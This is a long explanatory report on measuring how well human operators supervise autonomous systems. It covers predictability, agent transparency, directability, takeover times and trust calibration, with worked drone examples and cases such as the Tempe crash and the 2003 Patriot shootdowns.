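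Eye tracking can show that an operator looked at the wind speed, but not that the operator understood it. It therefore covers only level 1 (perception), and even there the evidence is mixed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant. Four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure, but researchers can compute many such measures, so a few correlations will occur by chance. Fixations are also ambiguous, since a long one may indicate careful reading, confusion or a heavy workload. Glasses and changing light interfere with the recording, and *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* points out that eye tracking misses anything the operator hears.

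### Forecasting the next action

Evaluators should test predictability separately. McDermott and colleagues use a definition that covers both what the machine intends to do and how the situation will develop if nothing changes. An operator might foresee that drone 4 will enter the valley but not that the gusts will force it down, so the evaluator should ask about both.

The most direct test is to freeze the simulation, ask the operator what the system will do next, and compare the forecast with what it does. The operator's own commands would change what the system does, so the evaluator should run a copy of the simulation from that moment without further commands and use it for the comparison. A random event, such as a lost GPS signal, can also make a sensible forecast look wrong, so the evaluator should run the copy several times and treat the most common outcome as the correct answer.

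Xu and colleagues used a different score. They asked pilots which building the drones would finish next and how many drones were likely to stop within a minute, and gave a point when the answer was consistent with the pilot's stated reason. This avoids penalizing pilots for bad luck, but it measures the coherence of their reasoning rather than their ability to predict the system. A pilot who reasons correctly from a mistaken idea of the drones' return rule would get full marks.

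Scoring forecasts by outcome can overstate how well an operator understands an autonomous system, because such systems mostly carry on with what they are doing. Suppose an evaluator collects 20 forecasts, and the drone continues on its route in 16 cases and turns back in four. An operator who always answers "it will continue" is right 80 per cent of the time, even with no idea when the drone will turn back. Averaging the success rates for the two actions gives (16/16 + 0/4) / 2 = 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. Evaluators should therefore include many moments when the system is about to change course and report those results separately.

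Evaluators can also ask the operator for a probability. If an operator gives a 70 per cent chance that a drone will turn back and it does, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it continues, the error is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average over many forecasts, called the Brier score, is lowest for people whose forecasts are accurate and suitably confident. Both matter when an operator is deciding whether to check on a drone or leave it alone.

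### Revealing more of the machine's reasoning

The US Army Research Laboratory set out to test whether showing operators more information helps, as it should if observability and predictability depend on information. It used its situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe in *Humans and Autonomy*. An agent here is software that makes plans and either carries them out or recommends them. Its display can show the agent's actions and plans (level 1), its reasoning (level 2) and the outcomes it predicts (level 3), with or without the uncertainty of those predictions. For example, a search drone's display would show a new route at level 1. Level 2 would add that gusts in the valley exceed the limit, and level 3 would add that the drone is predicted to land with 20 per cent of its charge left, plus or minus ten percentage points.

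*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model in a simulated base defence. In each of 24 scenarios, the agent offered two plans for using unmanned vehicles and recommended one. Alerts then gave the participant reasons to prefer the recommended plan in 63 per cent of scenarios and the other plan in the rest. Each participant did eight scenarios with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels, including uncertainty.

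Participants made better decisions as they were given more information. When they could see the agent's reasoning, they accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. Neither response time nor workload increased, although earlier research had found that extra information could increase one or the other. In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions and found that showing it improved decisions further, most clearly by helping people reject a bad recommendation.

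Both experiments measured decisions, and good decisions are only indirect evidence of awareness. They also asked participants to compare two plans, a task in which the agent's reasons are obviously useful. Results from other tasks are more mixed. Barnes and colleagues report that, for a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, showing predictions improved people's awareness but showing uncertainty added nothing. In a convoy simulation, short explanations made operators less likely to follow the agent's bad advice, but superfluous information hurt their performance.

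van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021, eight of which used the SAT model. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency. Only two experiments found a higher workload, and in one of those the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, perhaps because there was more text to read. But only nine measured situation awareness at all, with mixed results. None tested the model of observability, predictability and directability that Johnson and colleagues built for engineers.

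Giving people more information about what a system is doing does not always help. In one case, a robot displayed messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve people's awareness, presumably because they had already worked that out. In another, operators of several unmanned vehicles took longer to respond to an agent's plans when they had more information about those plans.

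Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. When the display showed automatic activity beside the relevant pump or valve, operators responded faster, detected more deviations and found the task less complex. When a single agent ran the whole plant and extra screens displayed its activities, awareness did not improve, and operators detected fewer deviations and checked the plant's state less often. Watching the agent may have taken their attention away from the plant. The automation also differed between the two cases, so the placement of the information may not fully explain the results.

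Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, often students, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The results also depended on the choice of instrument. In one experiment, SAGAT showed a benefit from transparency and the SART questionnaire did not, so a team that had used only SART would have concluded that the display made no difference.

Later work has examined when extra information helps. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explainability, which means clarifying it. In simulated tasks, the effects of both depended on how much the person and the agent relied on each other to do the work. This is consistent with interdependence analysis. If a drone can reliably replan its own route, explaining the new route may only distract the operator. But if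 the operator has to judge whether the route is safe, they need the reasons for it.

Xu and colleagues' pilots had a similar problem with their display, which could overlay the live scan, the planned waypoints and each building's safety boundaries. Most pilots kept every layer on, but one switched off the scan because it cluttered the view, and another was unsure what the drones were doing when the scan and waypoints appeared together. An earlier version of the display also centred on, rotated towards and followed any drone the pilot selected. This let pilots take a close look faster, but they complained that they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the final version zooms in more gently and only marks the selected drone.

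## Measuring whether the operator can redirect the system in time

An operator who understands that gusts have closed the valley still has to redirect four drones. An evaluator checks which commands the operator has, whether the drones obey them, and whether the change happens soon enough. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also counts the machine's influence on the operator as directability, such as a drone's ability to make its operator look up from a camera picture. This influence matters because the time available to respond starts running when the hazard appears, even if the operator isn't looking yet.

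### Levels of command

Most systems accept commands at several levels. The table shows how each might work for the four search drones.

| Level | In the valley | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The operator flies one drone out by hand | The other three go unwatched, and any radio delay makes steering harder |
| Waypoint | The operator draws a new route for each drone | Several inputs per drone |
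| Play | The operator calls "avoid the valley" for all four | The designers must have prepared that play |
| Goal | The operator ranks a safe return above finishing the search | The operator may not foresee what the drones will do about it |
| Stop | The operator halts all four where they are | Hovering uses up battery charge |

A play works like a rehearsed move in team sports. The operator names the type of task and the place, and the software chooses the vehicles, routes and camera settings. The operator can also set some of these details.

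*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises more than four years of work on such interfaces at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. One design let a pilot move freely between levels of control, from stick and throttle up to spoken plays. At an intermediate level, the pilot used the stick to bend a line extending from the aircraft's nose on the map, which the aircraft then followed. Nineteen drone operators who saw the design in storyboards and a simulation thought it promising, though this is only their opinion of a prototype.

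Pilots could usually draw such a path in under a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this would save 90 per cent of the attention needed to fly the same path by hand. The estimate compares drawing time with a calculated flying time, so it assumes the pilot can ignore the aircraft after drawing the path, which would be unwise in a gusty valley.

### Measures of directability

Interdependence analysis produces a list of the changes an operator may need to make. With that list, an evaluator can measure:

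- coverage, the share of needed changes that the operator can command at all
- effort, the number of inputs per change
- success rate, the share of attempted changes that the system carries out as the operator intended
- latency, the time from the operator's command until the system's behaviour changes

Suppose the drone analysis lists ten changes and the operator can command nine of them. Coverage is 90 per cent, but an evaluator should also report which change is missing, since it may be the only one that matters when the wind turns. Success rates for individual drones can also mislead. If each of the four drones independently obeys 95 per cent of commands, all four will obey a command to leave the valley only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

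The effort needed to redirect a system matters most when the operator has another job. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) reports a training exercise in Florida in which two fighter crews each controlled two semi-autonomous aircraft. A pilot who is also flying a fighter has far less time to draw routes than someone at a desk.

The measured latency depends on when the evaluator stops timing. ISO/IEC divide a change of state into a launching phase, in which the system starts the necessary internal operations, and sometimes an adaptation phase, in which it adjusts to how its surroundings react. A drone that turns into a headwind has launched the change once its software accepts the new route, but it may need several more seconds to steady itself on that route. An evaluator who stops timing when the software accepts the route will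 miss those seconds. If the change fails, the system may have to return to its previous state and try again, which takes more time and power.

The success rate should include failures in how people give commands, such as the Melbourne pilot's "hold position" command, which reached no aircraft. A similar problem appeared with a control station at the Air Force Research Laboratory, from which one person managed a dozen simulated vehicles by calling plays. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, by Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), describes the station. In one of the laboratory's experiments with it, eight people with military experience made 388 play calls, 385 by mouse and only three by speech.

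The operators may have avoided speech because the software misheard nearly a quarter of the spoken words. Two operators spoke a command but did not confirm it on the screen straight away, and the spoken plays took 14 minutes on average to complete. A log of spoken commands would have shown a prompt response despite the delay in confirming them.

### Experiments with plays and divided tasks

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) tested whether plays improve performance. NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and Israeli partners ran the experiment with six pairs of young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones in eight-minute missions, with one partner watching a building in a city and the other a suburban road. They marked civilian vehicles, tracked military ones and answered chat messages.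 If a military vehicle acquired a gun, they had to confirm the gun with a second drone's camera and fire on the vehicle.

Every pair worked under three conditions. In the first, manual control, they set each drone's route and moved its camera themselves. In the second, they also had camera tools, including one that pointed two cameras at the same spot. In the third, they had plays for watching a point, patrolling a road and preparing an attack.

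| Average result | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time per attack in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Overall score, weighted by priority | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Plays halved the time per attack in the city but made no significant difference on the road. The camera tools were as fast as plays, so an evaluator who measured only time would have rated the two equally, but participants who used the camera tools attacked only a third of the armed vehicles correctly.

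The abstract presents plays as better overall, but their lead over manual control in overall score was not statistically significant. The sample of twelve gamers without military experience was also small and unusual. The experiment gives decent evidence that a play speeds up the multi-step task it was written for, but little evidence about anything else. The experiment's designers knew the missions in advance and could write plays to match, whereas the search drones' designers may never have thought of a play for a closed valley.

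Needing fewer commands does not always save time. In one of the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people supervising one or three aircraft took longer to reroute them when automation was high, because they spent time checking a route planner that sometimes made mistakes. In another, participants assigned new photography tasks to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft. They completed both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. A busier version of the experiment suggested that the mismatch slowed people because they acted on a wrong belief about how much the software was doing.

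The laboratory also compared two ways of changing the level of automation during a mission. Participants were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes, but slightly slower at analysing images, when they chose the level themselves than when the software chose it based on their performance. Strongly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they objected. Two operators at identical stations may therefore supervise systems that behave quite differently, so a test should record each operator's settings.

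### The time budget

A command helps only if its effect arrives before the hazard does. The operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and enter the command, and the command then has to travel to the machine and change its movement. If H is the time the hazard allows, the operator is in control only if

detection + understanding + decision + action + link and machine delay < H.

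Suppose drone 4 is flying at 15 metres per second and is 900 metres from the valley when another drone reports gusts above the limit. It will reach the valley in 60 seconds, so H = 60. The table gives invented but plausible times for an operator who is watching the map and for one who is studying what might be a jacket in a camera image.

| Step | Watching the map | Studying the picture |
|---|---|---|
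| Detect the wind reading | 6 s | 58 s |
| Understand that drone 4 is heading for the gusts | 8 s | 12 s |
| Decide on the detour | 6 s | 8 s |
| Select the drone and send the route | 6 s | 7 s |
| Radio delay and turn | 4 s | 5 s |
| Total | 30 s | 90 s |

If the operator is watching the map in 16 of 20 runs and studying the picture in the other four, the drone flies into the gusts in those four runs, when the total time is 90 seconds. This happens even though the mean total is (16 × 30 + 4 × 90) / 20 = 42 seconds, which is 18 seconds less than the time available.

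Real response times spread out more smoothly, but the problem remains. They are often roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve and a few responses take very long. With a median of 35 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, the mean is again about 42 seconds. About 18 per cent of responses take longer than 60 seconds, and one in 20 takes longer than 94. An evaluator should therefore report the share of responses that miss the deadline and the slowest response times.

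Designers can also use the time budget to identify which delays to shorten. A perfect radio link would save the distracted operator at most five seconds, which is not nearly enough. An alert that cut detection from 58 seconds to ten would reduce the total from 90 seconds to 42, leaving the operator enough time to bring the drone home.

The deadline H also varies, since gusts can rise faster than expected and a drone may be closer to the valley. Slow responses and short deadlines may coincide, because bad weather creates both more hazards and more work for the operator. Several drones may also need attention at once, so some must wait. Evaluators should measure the whole response in realistic runs rather than add up the average times for each step from separate tests.

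### Takeover times in automated driving

The largest body of data on how quickly operators respond comes from cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses this definition and takes 519 takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, from the 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports the same range and an average of 2.72 seconds.

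Each of the 519 times is the mean for a group of drivers in one experimental condition, so the data do not show how long the slowest drivers took or what share of drivers would miss a given deadline. They therefore do not establish that three seconds' warning is enough.

Measurements of individuals are more useful for that purpose. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton argue that researchers should report full distributions because of this tail. Some drivers may have seen no need to hurry, so 25.7 seconds is not a measure of how fast a person can respond in an emergency.

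Takeover times on real roads may differ from those in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers are probably trained and expecting trouble, which would make them faster than an owner who is reading a message.

A driver may take over quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel within a second and then steering into the next lane without looking. Researchers therefore also record how sharply the driver steers and brakes, how close the car comes to the obstacle, and the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept the same course and speed.

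### The Tempe crash

In all these measurements, something prompts the driver. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

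The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' data needed more than three times that long to take over.

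The operator of the Uber test car was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The investigators found that she had repeatedly looked down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up only about a second before impact. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

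Attention fades even in people who are trying hard to maintain it. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Fading attention lengthens detection, the only step in the time budget that can go on indefinitely. A ten-minute simulator session in which the car alerts the driver cannot measure this effect, so an evaluator also needs long, uneventful runs in which the hazard arrives without an alert.

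### Handing over control

ISO/IEC define transfer of control as a change in who controls the system. One party releases a set of control points, the parts of the interface where commands can act, such as a switch or a software function. The other party takes them over and may have to confirm this. Using the controls is a separate step, so a driver whose hands have just reached the wheel has completed the transfer but has not yet avoided a hazard.

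Under the specification, designers should estimate how much time, energy and other resources a transfer of control will take, and reduce uncertainty for both the human and the system. A driver may not know whether the car is still braking, and the car may be unable to distinguish a deliberate grip on the wheel from an accidental touch. Two faults deserve their own tests: a gap in which neither party has control, and an overlap in which both give commands.

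For the drones, a gap in control might arise when the operator switches drone 4 to manual steering and then turns to an alarm from drone 2. If the autopilot has already disengaged, nobody is flying drone 4. An evaluator can test for this by interrupting the operator halfway through a transfer, then checking the operator's account of whether the operator or the autopilot was in control against the drone's log.

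### When the link fails

A remote operator may also lose control without warning because the radio link fails. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote driver to steer it through. If the connection drops halfway, the remote driver can do nothing, and the automated system has to act where its designers never intended it to drive.

The usual fallback is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring the vehicle to a stable stop with as little danger as possible. Simply braking in a straight line may not achieve this. In earlier simulations of an urban road, several of the same researchers found that a following car could well run into the back of a vehicle that stopped this way. At roadworks, people on foot can also be in danger. A vehicle can minimise the risk only if it can perceive its surroundings and choose where to stop.

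Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can complete such a manoeuvre without the link, using a system built for that purpose. This shifts the main safety requirement from the mobile network, which no carmaker controls, to the vehicle. It also limits where remote drivers can take the vehicle, because the fallback system must handle the roadworks that the automated system could not, at least well enough to stop. The proposal is a concept with a worked example and has not yet been shown to work on the road. An ISO standard on these manoeuvres instead makes them a function of the automated driving system.

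A drone cannot pull over and wait as a car can. Hovering drains the battery, and above the wind limit a drone cannot hold its position. For each stretch of the route, evaluators should ask where the drone would go if the link failed there, and whether it could reach that place in the current wind. They should also check how long the drone waits before treating the link as lost. At 15 metres per second, a drone that waits ten seconds flies another 150 metres towards the valley.

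### Twenty drivers out of twenty

Carmakers need to know whether ordinary drivers can cope when an assistance system fails or does something unexpected. European manufacturers and suppliers set out a common test in the RESPONSE 3 project's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), published in 2009. Evaluators choose a scenario, such as a sudden unwanted steering movement, and decide in advance what counts as coping, such as staying in the lane. They then test 20 drivers, all of whom must pass.

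If 15 per cent of drivers would fail, the probability that 20 drivers chosen at random all pass is 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9 per cent. Because this is below 5 per cent, evaluators can reject a failure rate of 15 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence level if all 20 pass. The exact upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 per cent.

A test that all 20 drivers must pass is a weak guarantee. If one driver in 20 would lose control, the system still has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of passing. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, accepts the test as evidence for a class of situations in which at least 90 per cent of drivers should avoid harm. Showing that 90 per cent rate at 95 per cent confidence would take 29 drivers without a failure.

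| Failure rate to rule out | Drivers needed, all passing |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Few manufacturers could put 2,995 people through one scenario, let alone every scenario that matters. If a fault occurs 1,000 times a year across a fleet of cars, 20 passes are compatible with as many as 139 drivers a year failing to cope. A brief drift within an empty lane and a collision with a lorry can both count as one failure, so evaluators have to assess severity separately to judge whether that number is tolerable. For rare faults that could kill, they also need other evidence, such as proof that the vehicle can limit the harm when the driver does nothing.

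The calculation also assumes that the 20 drivers resemble the people who will use the car, and that the test conditions resemble real driving. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment are likely to be more alert than commuters driving home. Testing the same driver 20 times would mostly measure that driver's ability.

The drone operator in the time budget example responded too late in one run out of five. If 20 operators each had that chance of being late, the probability that all 20 would pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, so the test would almost certainly expose the problem. But if the evaluator began every run with the operator looking at the map, all 20 would respond in about 30 seconds and pass.

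## Measuring whether the operator relies on the system to the right degree

An operator who can see what the drones are doing and redirect them in time must still decide when to step in. Stepping in too rarely lets the system's mistakes through, and stepping in too often loses much of the system's benefit. To study this, evaluators have to distinguish trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that the system will help when the situation is uncertain and risky. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a proposed route or leaving an autopilot on. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves trust for the task and conditions at hand.

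Trust and reliance often differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a drone operator who distrusts the route planner may accept its four routes because there is no time to draw them by hand.

The goal is calibrated trust rather than high trust, so an operator who distrusts a poor system has judged it correctly. A pleasant voice or a month of calm weather could raise operators' trust in the drones without making the planner any better at handling gusts.

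### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding it when it is right. Suppose the drones' software proposes 200 routes over a series of simulated searches, and the operator accepts or rejects each one. Of these routes, 190 are safe and ten lead into gusts above the drones' limit.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
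|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route (system right) | 186 (appropriate reliance) | 4 (under-reliance) | 190 |
| Dangerous route (system wrong) | 8 (over-reliance) | 2 (appropriate rejection) | 10 |

The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong proposals that the operator accepts, is 8/10 = 80 per cent. The under-reliance rate, the share of right proposals that the operator rejects, is 4/190 = 2.1 per cent. Overall accuracy is high, at (186 + 2)/200 = 94 per cent, even though the operator accepted eight of the ten dangerous routes.

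The reason is that accuracy gives each rate a weight that depends on how often the system errs. If e is the system's error rate, U the under-reliance rate and O the over-reliance rate,

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − U) + e(1 − O).

With e = 0.05, the difference between catching every error and catching none is only five percentage points. Accuracy can even rank operators the wrong way round:

| Operator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
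|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every route | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| The operator above | 80% | 2.1% | 94% |
| A sceptic who rejects 9 dangerous and 13 safe routes | 10% | 6.8% | 93% |

The sceptic accepts seven fewer dangerous routes than the operator above and rejects nine more safe ones. The sceptic therefore does better if accepting a dangerous route is more than 9/7 (about 1.3) times as bad as rejecting a safe one. That is very likely when accepting a dangerous route can destroy a drone and rejecting a safe one wastes a few minutes.

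Researchers do not always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Some studies add the two rates or take their ratio, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The sum can give a cautious operator and a credulous one the same score. The ratio does not show how often an operator errs overall, since rates of 10 and 5 per cent give the same result as rates of 40 and 20 per cent.

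Rare errors also leave little data. If the planner erred once in 1,000 routes, an evaluator would need about 10,000 routes to see ten errors. Even then, if operators accepted eight of the ten, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Planting errors in a simulation is more practical, but operators who meet too many will probably become warier than they would be in service. It is safer to plant one or two late in each session and test more operators.

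### Whether the system changed the operator's mind

An operator who accepts a proposal may not have relied on it, because they might have made the same choice without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method from Schemmer and colleagues, in which the person answers once before seeing the machine's advice and again afterward. The evaluator counts only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagreed and one of them was right.

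Suppose the drone operator had marked each route as safe or unsafe before seeing the software's advice. The operator correctly marked five of the ten dangerous routes as unsafe, but then switched to the software's wrong answer on three of them. The operator's relative self-reliance, the share of correct first answers kept despite wrong advice, is 2/5 = 40 per cent. The operator also wrongly marked 40 of the 190 safe routes as unsafe, and corrected 36 of those answers after seeing the advice, so relative AI reliance is 36/40 = 90 per cent. Ideally, both would be 100 per cent.

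The operator deferred to the planner in only three of the eight dangerous acceptances. In the other five, the operator had already made the same mistake, so better wind information would help more than a warning not to trust the planner.

The method suits a simulator better than a real mission, because someone supervising four drones has no time to judge every route twice. The method may also affect what it measures. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests that answering first may change how people view the advice, because they can compare it with their own performance.

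### Questionnaires, physiology and behaviour

Evaluators mostly measure trust by asking people about it. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) singles out two questionnaires. The Checklist for Trust between People and Automation has 12 items covering qualities such as reliability and integrity. The Trust Perception Scale is specific to robots and has a 14-item version that evaluators can repeat during a trial to track changes in trust.

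Many researchers measure trust with their own questions rather than validated tools. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on people and robots, found that 26.5 per cent of studies used custom questions and 20.6 per cent used validated tools. Even established scales may not be interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that the trust scales it compared measured different things.

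Physiological measures can be used to assess trust without asking the operator about it. Researchers have recorded the brain's response when people watch an automated system make an error, and have linked pupil activity to trust between people. However, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) warns that the relation between bodily states and trust is complex, which makes the signals hard to interpret. For example, a drone operator's pupils may widen because of distrust, a harder task or a darker room.

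Behavioural measures record what the operator does. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* distinguishes intervening (taking over from the machine) from relying (leaving it alone when there is no alert). *How Can I Trust You?* notes that people in a self-driving car may also show reliance by watching the road less. These measures need interpretation, because an operator may take over in response to an outside event rather than out of distrust.

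*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low. In an experiment where the automation's reliability varied, people depended on it more as it improved and less as it got worse, but their trust ratings did not change. One explanation, from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, is that a harder task can make people depend on the machine more while also causing it to make more errors, which lowers their trust.

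In one of Verhagen's experiments, a simulated rescue with 72 participants, situation awareness, workload and the number of messages people sent helped predict how well the team did, but trust and reliance did not. In another, 80 people worked with a software agent that gave three weather warnings. The second was wrong, and the agent apologised and gave an explanation. Among people who carried out some actions jointly with the agent, trust did not return to its original level. An evaluator looking for high trust would have marked these teams down, even though their trust followed the agent's actual trustworthiness most closely.

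### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

The US Army tried several of these measures in 2020 at Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers tested armed robotic vehicles in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Eight soldiers served as operators and gunners in four robotic-vehicle crews. Four others crewed the two modified armoured vehicles from which soldiers commanded the robots. All of them had practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

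The published scores cover seven engagements for each robotic-vehicle crew. A crew needed at least 70 out of 100 points to qualify in an engagement. Two crews qualified in all seven, and a third crew qualified in six. The least experienced crew qualified in only three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

Trust was much lower than these scores might suggest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the robotic-vehicle operators rated their trust in systems such as the 360-degree cameras at 25.9 on average, and the gunners rated theirs at 50.6. When they rated the robotic vehicle's trustworthiness from 1 to 7, operators averaged 1.57 and gunners 3.50, both below the neutral score of 4. Soldiers said they were unsure how reliable the equipment was, and they did many tasks by hand despite substantial training.

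The good gunnery scores are compatible with the low trust ratings. If crews did much of the work by hand, the scores reflect the soldiers' skill more than the quality of the autonomy. The crews' low trust may also have been justified, since these were early prototypes with faulty displays and a speed limit in autonomous mode. To determine whether it was, evaluators would have had to record each occasion when a crew could have used an autonomous function, whether the crew used it, and whether it would have worked. Brewer and colleagues report attitudes and scores but no rates of over- or under-reliance.

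The team did find a reason to be careful with ratings. Gunners rated the vehicles' self-driving ability poorly even though they had not used it, perhaps because they had picked up the operators' opinion. The team also analysed crews' conversations during four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", generally made up 6 to 8 per cent of the talk, but only about 4 per cent in the run with the lowest score. Four runs are far too few to establish a measure, but analysing conversation has the advantage of not interrupting the crew.

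### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system that can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a study of the human causes. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) attributes the incidents partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily.

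The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew fired within its rules of engagement. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

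The crew also had little information for checking the computer's output. Their communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had not loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the British board of inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

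*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a different kind of mistake behind the downing of the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby to allow a second check before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This was a failure of predictability as much as of trust, and a trust questionnaire would probably not have revealed it.

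The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but that in 30 days its crews faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so 4.1/(4.1 + 9), or 31 per cent, of its alarms would be false. A crew told that the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time could easily trust an alarm far too much.

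People often underweight how rare something is, a tendency called base rate neglect. von Felten and colleagues tested how this tendency combines with biased software in an online experiment. With the software's help, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The software was trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for people to rely on the advice appropriately and reinforced their neglect of how rare dengue is. The participants were lay people, not missile operators, but Patriot's overly broad criteria created a similar combination of biased software and base rate neglect.

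Two of Patriot's 11 US engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. This is the share of firings that were wrong. To calculate an over-reliance rate, an evaluator would also need the number of false tracks that crews recognised and left alone.

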